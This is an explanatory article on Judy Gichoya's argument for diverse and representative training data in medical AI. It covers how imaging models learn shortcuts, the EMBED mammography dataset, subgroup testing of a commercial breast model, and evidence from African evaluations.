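# Judy Gichoya on diverse and globally representative data for medical AI

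## Who Judy Gichoya is and what she argues

Judy Wawira Gichoya is an interventional radiologist, a doctor who operates through small punctures, guided by live imaging. She also researches medical informatics, the study of how health care collects and uses data, and works on health data science in Africa. She qualified in Kenya and is now an associate professor at Emory University in Atlanta, where she co-directs the Healthcare AI Innovation and Translational Informatics (HITI) Lab. She argues that developers should build and test medical AI on the range of patients it will serve.

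### How an imaging model learns

Many of the models Gichoya studies analyze medical scans. In *AI in healthcare and the future of medicine*, a Cook Medical podcast interview, she uses stroke as an example to explain how such models are usually trained. Developers collect CT scans, sort them into positive examples (stroke) and negative ones (no stroke), and give both to a neural network, which learns the patterns associated with each.

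The picking up is arithmetic. A scan reaches the network as a grid of brightness values. The network combines these through millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and puts out a value $p$ between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability of a stroke. The label $y$, which often comes from a radiologist's report, is 1 for a stroke and 0 for none. A loss function then scores the error, commonly as

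$$L = -[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

For a patient who had a stroke, the loss is about 0.1 if the output is 0.9 and about 2.3 if the output is 0.1. The training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over the training scans, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The formula doesn't refer to disease, and any feature that correlates with the label lowers the loss. A network may therefore learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Gichoya's example in Endovascular Today's *An Interview With Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS, FSIIM* (2024) is the chest tube. Doctors insert one to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can score well by finding tubes, but it will then do worst on patients who haven't been treated yet.

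Averaging errors across all scans also gives small groups of patients little weight. If one group supplies one scan in a hundred, the program can lower its average error by fitting everyone else more closely.

Developers train foundation models, the newer and more general kind, on an enormous amount of data before choosing the tasks. Gichoya told Cook Medical that the need for data and computing power confines this work to a few places, and that "all of us tend to be downstream users". A hospital that adopts such a model therefore depends on other people's choice of which patients to include in the training data.

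### Testing a model, and two ways to describe its data

Developers usually hold back some of their scans and test the finished model on those. A good score shows that the model works on other patients from the same source. External validation is a harder test that uses patients from a hospital or country that supplied none of the training data.

Gichoya's own career gives a reason to want diverse data. Three institutions where she trained or practised treated the same type of liver cancer differently. Two mostly used yttrium-90, a radioactive material delivered through the arteries that feed the tumour. The third mostly used chemoembolisation, which blocks those arteries and delivers chemotherapy, followed by ablation, which destroys the tissue directly. Even which patients reached her depended on relationships with the staff of the tumour board, the meeting that decides on treatment. She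 told Endovascular Today that a model predicting outcomes would encode each institution's habits and would be difficult to use across several of them.

Subgroup analysis means measuring a model's performance separately for each group of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and a model finds 95% of the cases in A and 60% of those in B. It has found 855 plus 60 cases, or 91.5% overall. That high overall figure hides the fact that the model misses four in ten patients in group B.

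A diverse dataset contains many kinds of patients in any proportions, while a representative dataset has the same mix of patients as the population in which the model will be used. In *How can we … address dataset scarcity challenges and mitigate algorithmic bias*, Rambabu (2025) describes the general demand as one for training data that represents patients, but which patients those are depends on the hospital. A collection of mammograms divided equally among Black, white and Asian women is diverse but would represent very few real clinics. Scans from one rural hospital in Kenya might represent that hospital's patients perfectly but include almost no one of European descent.

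The two aims can conflict. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, a representative sample of 10,000 women will include 200 women from that minority. If one woman in 200 has cancer, the sample will contain, on average, one cancer case from the minority, which is too few to measure a detection rate. To test the model on that group, researchers have to include more of its members than a representative sample would.

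### From Moi University to Emory

Gichoya grew up in a village in central Kenya and entered the medical school of Moi University, in the west of the country, in 2003. HIV was then the main problem in Kenyan medicine, and it had been disputed whether Africans could receive treatment at all. In *DSI*, the slides and notes of a 2022 talk, Gichoya reproduces what Andrew Natsios, the head of the US government's aid agency, told a congressional committee in June 2001. Natsios argued against supplying antiretroviral drugs, saying that Africa lacked the doctors, roads and refrigerated transport, and that Africans did not use clocks and so could not take pills on schedule.

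At Moi the physician Joe Mamlin treated HIV patients anyway, through a programme called AMPATH. Gichoya remembers the clinics' difficulty in tracking who had died, who was taking medicine, who was losing weight and what support each patient had. Staff used Excel spreadsheets and later an Access database, but ran into the limits of both. A plain list of visits doesn't show whether a patient who missed an appointment has died, moved away or stopped treatment.

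Mamlin asked his son, a physician with a gift for computing, to help while he was visiting. Gichoya told Cook Medical that this work led to OpenMRS, an open-source medical record system whose code anyone may use and change. She says it began at a San Francisco meeting of the American Medical Informatics Association. She came to OpenMRS as a medical student, and Podknife's *Judy Gichoya* (2021), the listing for another podcast interview, lists her as one of the people who built it.

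She later studied the project too. With Jonathan Sims, Gaurab Bhardwaj and Marcel Bogers, she wrote *Write Code, Save Lives* (2018), which divides the project's development from 2007 to 2016 into four phases. First, the founders' vision attracted contributors. Volunteers then joined because they wanted to add to something that was growing. Once the software was good enough that people wanted to take from it as well as contribute, the project needed formal governance. In the last phase, its stakeholders' interests began to compete. She has since described governance as vital to a growing community, and this applies equally to shared data and shared code.

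Gichoya also learned how data collected during patient care can go wrong by working on record systems on several continents. One of her examples is programmes that prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The programmes' records were not linked to those of the children's later health checks, so no one could use them to learn how the children fared, however many patients they covered.

Gichoya's interest in radiology came from her uncle's stroke. The family drove two hours to the nearest city for a CT scan of his head, drove home, and waited a week for the result. Kenya had 200 trained radiologists at the time, she recalls in a *Member Spotlight* profile by the Radiological Society of North America. Doctors have only hours to treat a stroke, so a result after a week comes far too late. The experience explains why she sees promise, as well as risk, in software that reads scans.

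She then studied health informatics and did a radiology residency in Indiana, trained in interventional radiology in Oregon, and moved to Emory. She told Brown (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, that when she arrived in the United States she became aware of race in ways she had not been in Kenya. The killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the uneven toll of COVID-19 then strengthened her resolve to study bias in AI.

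The HITI Lab has four lines of work. It builds datasets, the best known being the mammogram collection EMBED. It examines models for bias and fairness, and it checks how they perform in real use across inpatient, outpatient and emergency settings. It also trains data scientists from both clinical and computer science backgrounds. Training is a fairly recent addition to the official description. In early 2022, RSNA listed three domains, which included building models that combine text with images but did not include training.

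### Four claims

Her position comes down to four claims, and her own words support some of them more directly than others.

Gichoya argues that data should cover the patients on whom a model is used. She told Endovascular Today that her lab began building datasets to address existing gaps, and that it wants AI to be safe for every patient. She usually asks for "diverse" data, although her liver cancer example supports a more specific requirement, data from the place where the model will be used. Around 2020 she believed that more diverse datasets would solve the problem of bias, but, as she told Cook Medical, "it turns out that we can't". A colleague had suggested that the models could recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. She first thought this was a mistake, but her team confirmed it. She still builds diverse datasets, so her argument remains in a weaker form: wide coverage is necessary,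 but developers also need other checks.

Gichoya argues most explicitly that developers and hospitals should check a model's performance group by group. She told Brown that bias "exists in context", and that understanding it requires looking at subgroups, shortcuts and the setting in which a hospital uses the model. Her groups are clinical as well as racial, such as emergency patients and people with darker skin.

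Gichoya is willing to deploy a model that fails one group if it helps others enough. She described an HIV prevention model that improved outcomes for men but not for women. She would still deploy it because it saves lives, and would use the occasion to find out why women did not benefit and do something for them. Her reasoning is sound as long as deploying the model takes nothing away from women. If a clinic paid for it from a budget that had served both sexes, men would benefit partly at women's expense, and her example does not cover that case. Her approach also depends on someone doing the follow-up work, which a health system could easily postpone once average outcomes improve.

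Gichoya argues that datasets and tools should be open to others. She values the community that forms around shared work, and she told Endovascular Today that doing science in isolation is very lonely. She also values openness because it lets others check results. Her team released the code for its study of race recognition so that others could repeat the experiments, and she says this reproducibility has since supported the result.

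These arguments fit code better than patient records. Copying a program exposes no one, but a scan is part of someone's medical history. The laboratories with the most computing power can also do the most with free data. Gichoya is aware of these problems. The notes to her 2022 talk include the phrase "data colonialism", though only as an item in a list. Critics use the term for taking data from poorer countries so that the benefit and control go elsewhere. The 2021 interview listed on Podknife also covered her work on federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model and each keeps its own records. The clearest sign that she supports open data itself is *The Power of Open Health Data* (2026), a paper on which she is one of nineteen authors.

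Gichoya argues that people where the data arise should learn to build and judge models. In the interviews, she expresses this as a general enthusiasm for teaching. She told Brown that very few physicians can both program and practise medicine, and that training more of them excites her most. According to her profile at Emory's Winship Cancer Institute, *Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS*, she has mentored over 60 students from around the world.

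Gichoya applied the claim to Africa in her 2022 talk for DS-I Africa, a data science programme of the US National Institutes of Health. She proposed "hive learning", in which clinicians, data scientists and students teach one another in mixed groups. Her experience with unconnected HIV records suggests that location matters because someone who has worked in the clinic knows what a blank field means. She has also taught in Tanzania, in a programme for interventional radiologists. Its first three graduates, trained for Tanzania and Rwanda, finished in December 2021.

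### Where she makes the case

From her interviews alone, Gichoya would seem to be a researcher of American health care. In those with Endovascular Today, Brown and Cook Medical, she discusses race, skin tone, and intensive care and emergency patients, mostly in US hospitals. Kenya comes up as the place where her own story began, but none of the three interviews covers at length how a model built in Atlanta would perform in Nairobi.

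Her views on Africa appear mainly in talks and in papers with many authors. Besides the 2022 talk, she spoke in 2024 at the African meeting of AMLD, a series of machine learning conferences, and at the DS-I Africa consortium's meeting in Mauritius that November. The most recent of the joint papers, *Unleashing potential* (Panji, Ras and colleagues, 2026), reviews Africa's readiness for health data science. It identifies the shortage of high-quality, diverse datasets for training and evaluation as a large challenge for machine learning on the continent. Gichoya put her name to that position as the third of ten authors, though any of them may have written the wording.

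However, Emory University School of Medicine's *Judy Gichoya* lists her as first author of a 2023 journal editorial on global health, bias and diversity in imaging AI. She also led *Leveraging digital technologies to reduce cancer disparities in low-income and middle-income countries* (Gichoya, Mwavu and colleagues, 2025). This paper opens in a rural clinic in southwestern Uganda, where a doctor examines images of the cervix on a smartphone with help from AI and a specialist hundreds of miles away. It cites an estimate of more than 35 million new cancer cases by 2050, with up to 70% of deaths in low- and middle-income countries. It covers digital tools for cancer care in general, from education and screening to treatment, so it is more relevant to her hopes for such tools than to the make-up of the data behind them.

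## Which patients are in medical AI datasets, and the datasets her lab built

Gichoya argues for wider data on the grounds that existing data are narrow. In *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (2022), Celi, Cellini and colleagues measured how narrow the data were in papers published in 2019. Gichoya is thirteenth of the paper's fifteen authors.

### Where the data came from in 2019

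The team searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, for papers on AI or algorithms and found 30,576. Two reviewers screened a random 2,000, with a third settling disagreements, and kept the 368 that were original research in English applying AI to human medicine. The team used 1,600 of the 2,000 screening decisions to adapt BioBERT, a language model built for biomedical text, and tested it on the other 400. The model ranked an eligible paper above an ineligible one about 96% of the time. After it sorted the remaining papers, 7,314 were left.

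The model used only titles and abstracts, which often don't mention where the patients lived. Reviewers therefore took two random samples of 300 papers and looked for the country in the methods sections and supplements. They found it for 505 of the 600. American data appeared in 40.8% of those papers, Chinese data in 13.7%, British in 6.7% and German in 5.7%. Africa has about a sixth of the world's people, but the tables list only two African datasets, one from Zambia and one from South Africa, which make up 0.4% of the total.

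Across the 7,314 papers, 24.0% of authors worked at Chinese institutions and 18.4% at American ones, although American data were three times as common as Chinese data. Many researchers outside the United States were probably using American records, perhaps because they could download them. If so, the few hospitals that release data have a large influence on which patients the field studies.

These figures are now out of date, and they were rough even for 2019. Celi and colleagues covered only English-language papers from a single year. They counted papers, so a study of 200 patients counts as much as one of 200,000, and a popular public dataset counts once for every paper that uses it. The country a dataset came from also doesn't show which of that country's people are included.

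American data also made up 48.8% of one sample and 32.7% of the other, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. The team judged the samples comparable and pooled them, but the reviewers may have labelled them differently. One table lists four North Korean datasets, probably a mistake for South Korea. The American share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points. The African share is much more certain, since each sample of about 250 papers contained exactly one African dataset.

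### Mammography since then

Two later reviews, both with Gichoya among many authors, cover more recent research on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Miyawaki, Banerjee and colleagues reviewed studies that trained or tested AI on mammograms in *Global disparities in artificial intelligence-based mammogram interpretation for breast cancer* (2025). They limited the review to studies published in 2017, 2018, 2022 and 2023, and included 264 of the 5,774 they found.

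Nearly all the patients came from high-income countries, and none of the studies came from a low-income one. The World Bank classes Uganda as low-income but Kenya as lower-middle-income, so the lack of studies from low-income countries does not by itself rule out Kenyan data. At most a quarter of the studies reported race or ethnicity, and most of the patients in those that did were white.

Miyawaki and colleagues also report that the number of studies rose by 311%, from 28 in 2017–18 to 115 in 2022–23. Those two numbers add up to 143, not 264, so the growth rate may describe only some of the studies. Even as the number of studies grew, they did not include patients from the poorest countries.

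For *Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets*, Laws, Palmer and colleagues (2024) searched for every mammogram dataset that AI developers had mentioned up to June 2024 and found 254. Institutions held 190 of these privately, and barriers prevented access to another 36. Only 28, about one in nine, were accessible. Most came from Europe, East Asia and North America.

The original paper found that 32 datasets reported race or ethnicity and 76 reported whether patients were female or male. *Corrigendum to "Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets"* (2025) adds one dataset to each count. About seven in eight datasets still don't report race or ethnicity, so a hospital often can't find out whether a model was trained on data from patients like its own.

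Tests of finished products follow a similar geographic pattern. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, covers 26 studies from 14 countries in Europe, North America, Asia, Oceania and the eastern Mediterranean, but none from South America or sub-Saharan Africa. Subgroup analysis was also rare. Only seven studies reported separate results by breast density, although dense tissue makes tumours harder to see.

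### How the lab built EMBED

EMBED, a breast imaging dataset, is the Emory group's main attempt to fill part of this gap. Jeong, Vey and colleagues (2022) describe its construction in *The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)*. Gichoya is the fifteenth of sixteen authors, and medical papers usually list the people who directed the work near the end.

The scans came from four Emory hospitals: two community hospitals, a large inner-city hospital and a private academic one. The team included women aged 18 or over who had at least one mammogram in the archive from 2013 to 2020. This gave about 116,000 patients and 364,896 examinations, 77% of them for routine screening. Each examination includes several images, and the RSNA's data card for EMBED lists 3,383,659 images in total.

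The racial balance came from the hospitals' patients, so the team did not have to select women by race. About 45% of the institution's patients are African American. In the dataset, 41.6% are African American, 38.9% white and 6.5% Asian, and the race of 11.3% is unknown. *MammoClean* (2025), a project to standardise mammogram collections, describes EMBED as representative of the institutions that contributed to it. It is therefore diverse and fairly representative of Emory's patients, but not of the United States, where about one person in seven is Black.

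Even in a dataset as large as EMBED, only 3,733 patients (3.2%) have cancer. If the disease were equally common in every group, about 1,550 of them would be African American, and a detection rate of around 85% measured on them would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The 308 American Indian and Alaska Native patients would include only about ten with cancer, and the margin of error would exceed twenty points. EMBED is therefore large enough for a careful test on Black women, but not on every group it contains.

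Much of the work went into the labels. Radiologists at Emory record their findings in a program called MagView, using fixed codes for features such as the shape of a mass, the sharpness of its edge and the pattern of any calcium deposits. They also score each exam on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means normal and 5 means a strong suspicion of cancer.

Radiologists often circle a suspicious area, but the system saves the circle on a low-resolution copy of the mammogram, and the copy may be flipped left to right. A student marked the circles on 450 copies by hand, and the team trained a detector to find the rest. Another program matched each copy to its original and transferred the position of the circle. The team checked 2,000 matches and found three errors.

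The result was 40,826 marked regions. For 32,448 of them, the breast had only one recorded finding, so software could attach the radiologist's description automatically. Where a breast had several findings, a person would have to match each marked region to its finding.

The most informative labels come from tissue samples, which let a model learn from a pathologist's diagnosis instead of a radiologist's suspicion. When a woman has a biopsy or an operation, staff enter the pathologist's diagnosis, and the team sorted these diagnoses into seven levels of severity. If a sample shows both a high-risk cell change and cancer confined to the milk ducts, the dataset keeps both and marks the cancer as the worst result.

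These labels can still be wrong for some patients. According to the data card, diagnoses may be missing when another hospital took the sample. A woman who left Emory after a worrying mammogram could appear in the data without her cancer diagnosis. If Black and white women left at different rates, the labels would be biased even though the racial mix was even.

Earlier collections had less of this detail. Jeong and colleagues point out that a set of 640,000 mammograms made for the DREAM challenge, a competition, had no marked regions, and that fewer than 0.2% of its cases were positive. Another public collection, CBIS-DDSM, consists of scanned film, which differs technically from the digital images hospitals now produce.

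### What outsiders can use

Outside researchers can use about a fifth of the two-dimensional images under controlled access, according to *EMory BrEast Imaging Dataset (EMBED)*, the dataset's listing in Amazon's Registry of Open Data on AWS. Some items, including breast density, need further approval. In *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks*, Hwang, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) report that this public subset covers 23,264 patients, 42% of them Black and 39% white. Its racial mix is almost the same as that of the full collection.

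In the 2025 conference abstract *Emory Breast Imaging Dataset (EMBED) v2*, Isaac, Brown-Mulry and colleagues, including Gichoya, describe a second version of EMBED with ultrasound and MRI examinations and two more clinical sites. They say that over 300 institutions use the original and that companies have trained or tested several FDA-cleared products on it.

| | Full EMBED | Public subset | Version 2 |
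|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2013–2020 | 2013–2020 | 2013–2024 |
| Patients | about 116,000 | 23,264 | 260,815 |
| Black | 41.6% | 42% | 40.3% |
| White | 38.9% | 39% | 28.6% |
| Source | Jeong and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues | Isaac and colleagues |

Version 2 of EMBED no longer has the equal numbers of Black and white women that descriptions of the dataset often mention. It has more than twice as many Black patients as the original, though, so it is no worse for testing models on Black women.

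### What a scan loses when it becomes a picture

Gichoya also cares about the file format of the scans in a dataset. Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, which combine the image with tags that record details such as the scanner's maker, the side of the body and the view. Some tags contain instructions for turning the stored numbers into brightness. Ordinary image formats such as JPEG and PNG keep little besides the picture. Gichoya told Endovascular Today that this loss of metadata is one reason her lab spends so much time building datasets.

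The making of EMBED supports her point. When the team converted the mammograms to PNG, some came out pale and low in contrast, because General Electric and Hologic scanners encode brightness differently. The team went back to the tag that names the maker. For Hologic scans, they stretched the stored values $v$ across the full range:

$$v' = \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

This turns the darkest value into 0 and the brightest into 1. For General Electric scans, they applied a conversion function from each file's metadata. Someone who had received only the pale PNGs could not have reliably corrected them.

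For the simple task of separating standard views from magnified close-ups, a single DICOM tag was more accurate than a neural network trained on the images alone. The tag was right for all 5,000 images in a manual check, while the network was right 98.46% of the time. Jeong and colleagues caution that the tag may work only at Emory.

Metadata also helps researchers find shortcuts. Suppose one hospital has mostly Black patients, a high cancer rate and a make of scanner that the other hospitals don't use. A model could then learn to associate that scanner's images with cancer. A researcher can easily test for this if the file still includes the name of the scanner's maker.

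The same tags can identify patients, so a dataset's makers can't publish all of them. The EMBED team removed identifying details and shifted each patient's dates by a fixed amount, so two scans taken a year apart remain a year apart, but neither shows its true date. The team also dropped any tag that appeared in fewer than a tenth of the files, because corrupted metadata had produced more than 2,000 tags for a single file. This rule could also discard information specific to a rarely used scanner.

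Gichoya said the lab also has a set of one million chest X-rays, a set of knee X-rays and a set of intensive care records. She said it was adding synthetic data, which she had been sceptical of at first. Emory University School of Medicine lists her as a co-author of the paper on the knee set, dated October 2024.

### Describing who is in a dataset

Most mammogram datasets lack basic information about their patients, which the datasets' makers could often add without collecting new scans. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which presents the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project. Gichoya is the thirty-eighth of fifty authors.

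The project used a Delphi process, in which experts vote on draft proposals over several rounds. 194 people from 25 countries voted on 32 drafts, and 29 remained. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed overall, including through interviews and a public consultation. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a later article, adds that a committee of patients and members of the public guided the project, drawing on their own experience of health inequality.

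HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025) reports that eighteen of the recommendations concern documentation. Under these, dataset makers should describe what a dataset contains, including which people, and disclose its limitations and possible biases. The other eleven are for users of the data, who should look for groups that a model might serve badly. The project is based on the view that every dataset has limitations, so a dataset is less trustworthy if its makers disclose none.

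EMBED's data card is a good example of documentation, although it follows the RSNA's template. It gives the team's reasons for building the dataset, the types of hospital the patients came from, the patients the team excluded and the diagnoses that may be missing. Another hospital can use this information to judge how much its own patients differ.

Documentation can't add the missing patients, and its categories don't suit every country. In the United States, recording race separates groups whose care often differs. Nearly all patients in a Kenyan hospital would be recorded as the same race, so income or distance from the hospital might reveal more about differences in care.

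### Where EMBED stops

EMBED's patients all used one health system in and around Atlanta, and its scanners are less varied than its patients. *MammoClean* lists four manufacturers for the collection, but *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* used 451,642 EMBED images from 23,057 women, all taken on Hologic machines. That is nearly as many women as are in the whole public subset, which suggests that other makes are rare in it. A hospital with an older scanner from another company would learn little from a good result on those images.

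The reason for a scan also matters. Most examinations in EMBED are routine screens, which found cancer in about 1.2% of women a year. In a hospital where most women come because they have felt a lump, cancers would be more frequent and usually larger, even among women of the same age and race.

Treating EMBED's Black patients as a sample of Africans would therefore be a mistake. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* notes that patients in EMBED reported their own race, and Gichoya told Endovascular Today that race is a social and legal construct, not a biological difference. On her account, the label "Black" records how someone is classified in American society. Researchers can't infer from it how a woman in Kenya reached the hospital, how far her disease had advanced or which machine took the image. They can use EMBED to help check whether a model works for Black women in Atlanta, but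 a hospital in Nairobi would need to test the model on its own patients.

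## How models trained on narrow populations fail, and how far wider data helps

Suppose the Nairobi hospital tests a model from Atlanta and it performs poorly. More Kenyan training data might solve the problem or do nothing, depending on the cause. Gichoya's examples point to three causes: too little data from a group, shortcuts, and local habits of care that a model learns as if they were facts about disease.

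### Three causes of failure

Training gives small groups little weight, so a network may fit a rare kind of patient poorly, but it still outputs a number. Gichoya describes the problem in RSNA's *Addressing Bias in Imaging AI to Improve Patient Equity*, an article about her research: "AI does not know how to say, 'I do not know.'"

An invented example shows how such a failure can stay hidden until the model moves. A test set contains 1,000 cancers, 900 from city women and 100 from women in a rural district. The model finds 95% of the city cancers and 70% of the rural ones. If $w$ is the city women's share of the cancers, the overall detection rate is

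$$S = 0.95\,w + 0.70\,(1-w)$$

With $w = 0.9$, the developer reports that the model finds 92.5% of cancers. A clinic in the rural district has $w = 0$, so the same model finds 70% there and misses 30 in every hundred, not the seven or eight that the reported figure implies. If the model did badly because it had seen too few rural women, more scans of rural women should help. The number of those scans matters more than their share of the data. Five percent of a million scans is 50,000 examples, while half of a thousand is only 500.

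Shortcuts are harder to fix by adding more data. Besides the chest tube, Gichoya told Endovascular Today about pneumonia models that recognise intensive care patients from the location and the medical devices in the X-ray. Because pneumonia is common in intensive care, a model can score well this way. But it would also raise false alarms for intensive care patients with clear lungs, and could miss pneumonia in patients outside intensive care. Adding data from ten more hospitals where most pneumonia patients are in intensive care would only reinforce the shortcut. A smaller number of scans from outpatients with pneumonia and intensive care patients without it would help more, because they break the link between intensive care and pneumonia.

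Local habits of care cause problems with the labels a model learns from. In Gichoya's liver cancer example, pooling the data from all three institutions would blend their habits into a pattern that no hospital follows, unless the data also recorded why each patient received a treatment. Her other example is patients who need access for dialysis. She says their charts show that doctors never considered them for a transplant. A model trained on those charts to pick transplant candidates would repeat the omission, and adding more charts of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

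Deleting the race column from a dataset doesn't remove race from the images. In a study that Gichoya led, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, models used chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or white, with high accuracy for every type of image. A disease model that never receives a race label can therefore still use race if doing so lowers its training loss. Researchers don't know which image features the models use to predict race, so they can't simply remove them. Gichoya told *Endovascular Today* that models can also predict race from clinical notes, though perhaps less well, often because of words such as "difficult" or "aggressive".

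### A commercial model, group by group

Her group has run the kind of subgroup analysis she recommends on a product that hospitals already use. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested INSIGHT DBT, made by the South Korean company Lunit. Gichoya is the twelfth of the paper's thirteen authors. INSIGHT DBT is a model for detecting cancer in digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Lunit had trained it on about 160,000 examinations, 87% of them American and the rest South Korean. Only 4% of the patients were Black.

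The team ran it on about 163,000 screening examinations of 59,358 women in EMBED, which includes similar numbers of Black and white women. In 1,368 of these examinations, a radiologist had seen something abnormal and a biopsy or operation then confirmed cancer. At the company's threshold, the model flagged 73% of those cancers and wrongly flagged 7% of the other examinations. The last column of the table gives the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen examination with cancer above a randomly chosen one without.

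| Group | Cancers | Share found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 653 | 71% | 0.91 |
| White women | 619 | 77% | 0.92 |
| Asian women | 61 | 69% | 0.88 |
| Extremely dense breasts | 51 | 62% | 0.87 |
| Examinations with calcifications | 627 | 66% | 0.80 |
| Invasive cancers | 914 | 83% | 0.94 |
| Non-invasive cancers | 454 | 55% | 0.85 |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues report no statistically significant difference by race, ethnicity or age, and the AUCs for Black and white women are almost equal. However, I would not yet conclude that the detection rates are equal.

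Chance alone would produce a gap of six percentage points or more roughly one time in seventy, based on a simple comparison of the two published rates. But comparing many groups will turn up some gaps like this by luck, and the two groups may have had different kinds of cancer, so the result needs to be replicated.

The differences between kinds of cancer are much larger. The model missed nearly half of the non-invasive cancers, which often appear only as specks of calcium. Three-dimensional images may show such specks poorly, so the imaging technique may explain part of the weakness.

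The result gives mixed support to the case for wider data. A training set that was 4% Black did not produce a large racial gap, perhaps because 4% of such a large collection is still several thousand examinations. A hospital that checked only race would have missed the model's main weakness. Lunit helped fund the study, and three Lunit employees are among its authors. EMBED's reliance on Hologic scanners limits this result too.

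### Why fairness at one hospital may not carry over

Developers can also correct a model's unfairness directly during training. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such corrections still work when a model is used somewhere new. Gichoya is the third of its five authors. The team trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality at all. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom a model wrongly clears. Without correction, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

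To see whether demographic information played a part, the team froze each model's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from them. Models whose features predicted these attributes more accurately also had larger fairness gaps. This correlation is consistent with the models using demographic shortcuts, but doesn't prove that they do.

Several correction methods closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of accuracy. The team then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

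A simple sum explains how this happens. If $G$ is the gap between women and men, and $\Delta$ is the change in each group's error rate after the move, then

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + (\Delta_{\text{women}} - \Delta_{\text{men}})$$

Correcting a model at the hospital where it was developed shrinks the gap between groups there, $G_{\text{old}}$, but not the bracketed term, which is the difference in how much each group's error rate changes at a new hospital. One model trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays had almost equal error rates for women and men there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it wrongly cleared rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Patients, disease rates and imaging can all differ between hospitals, and these differences may harm one group more than another.

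Yang and colleagues found that models whose features carried the least demographic information had, on average, smaller gaps between groups at new sites than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original site. One way to build such a model is to train a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's features, and to adjust the model until those predictions fail. But a model may need information about sex, which affects the risk of some diseases. The fairer models also sometimes gave less reliable probabilities for some groups.

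The study gives a strong reason to test models at every new site. It provides less evidence on which training data to collect, and it included no African hospital. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets recorded race, so its evidence on how racial fairness carries over between sites comes from those two American institutions.

Wider training data seems to help accuracy. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that training on data from several centres improved performance on outside data. Some models in the review lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, when researchers tested them elsewhere.

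### Synthetic X-rays

When real scans of a group are scarce, a generative model can produce artificial ones. Gichoya and her colleagues tried this with a diffusion model, which creates an image by starting with pure noise and removing it in small steps. They trained the model on CheXpert, Stanford's collection of chest X-rays, and used it to generate images for a chosen age, sex, race and disease.

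RSNA reports that disease models trained only on the synthetic images scored somewhat below those trained on real ones. Adding synthetic images to real ones improved results on test sets from Stanford, Boston and Emory, especially for rare conditions. Gichoya also sees a use for synthetic images in testing models. A team that suspects a weakness can request synthetic X-rays of only Black patients, or only patients with a support device, without collecting a new dataset each time.

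The generator can only recombine what it learned from its training data. Black patients make up 5.4% of CheXpert, according to the figures in Yang and colleagues, and all of its patients had their X-rays at Stanford. A request for Black patients therefore produces variations on X-rays of Black patients at Stanford. It would not reproduce the effects of older machines or the later stages of disease that a Kenyan hospital might see. A model could also pass every test on synthetic images and still fail on a feature missing from the generator's training data. Synthetic data can enlarge a small sample of African scans, but someone still has to collect that sample.

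### What happened when researchers tried models in Africa

Other researchers have tested models on African patients and questions, and their results differ on how much local data a model needs.

In an early test, *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2022) trained a model on ultrasound images from 1,792 patients in Spain to recognise whether an image showed the fetus's head, abdomen, thigh bone or chest. The model worked well in Denmark, but results were uneven across Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. It did well in Algeria, where the scanning protocol resembled the European one, which suggests that differences in equipment and technique caused much of the unevenness.

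The team then fine-tuned the model, retraining only its last four layers on a few local scans. Performance levelled off after about four to six patients per country. In Malawi, the AUC reached 99.2%, compared with 93.3% for a model trained on Malawian scans alone. Local data were useful, but adding a handful of patients to a large foreign dataset was enough. The team had only 25 patients per country, though, and used half of them for testing. The task was also to name a body part, which is much easier than diagnosing a disease.

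The main African test for language models is *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a set of 15,275 medical questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 countries. The researchers tried 30 models, which scored from 17% to 79% on the experts' multiple-choice questions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored about nine points lower on these than on questions from the American licensing exam. Olatunji said in Georgia Tech's *New Dataset Makes Health Chatbots Like Google's MedGemma More Mindful* that models ranked sickle-cell disease too low as a possible cause of symptoms because it is less common in the United States.

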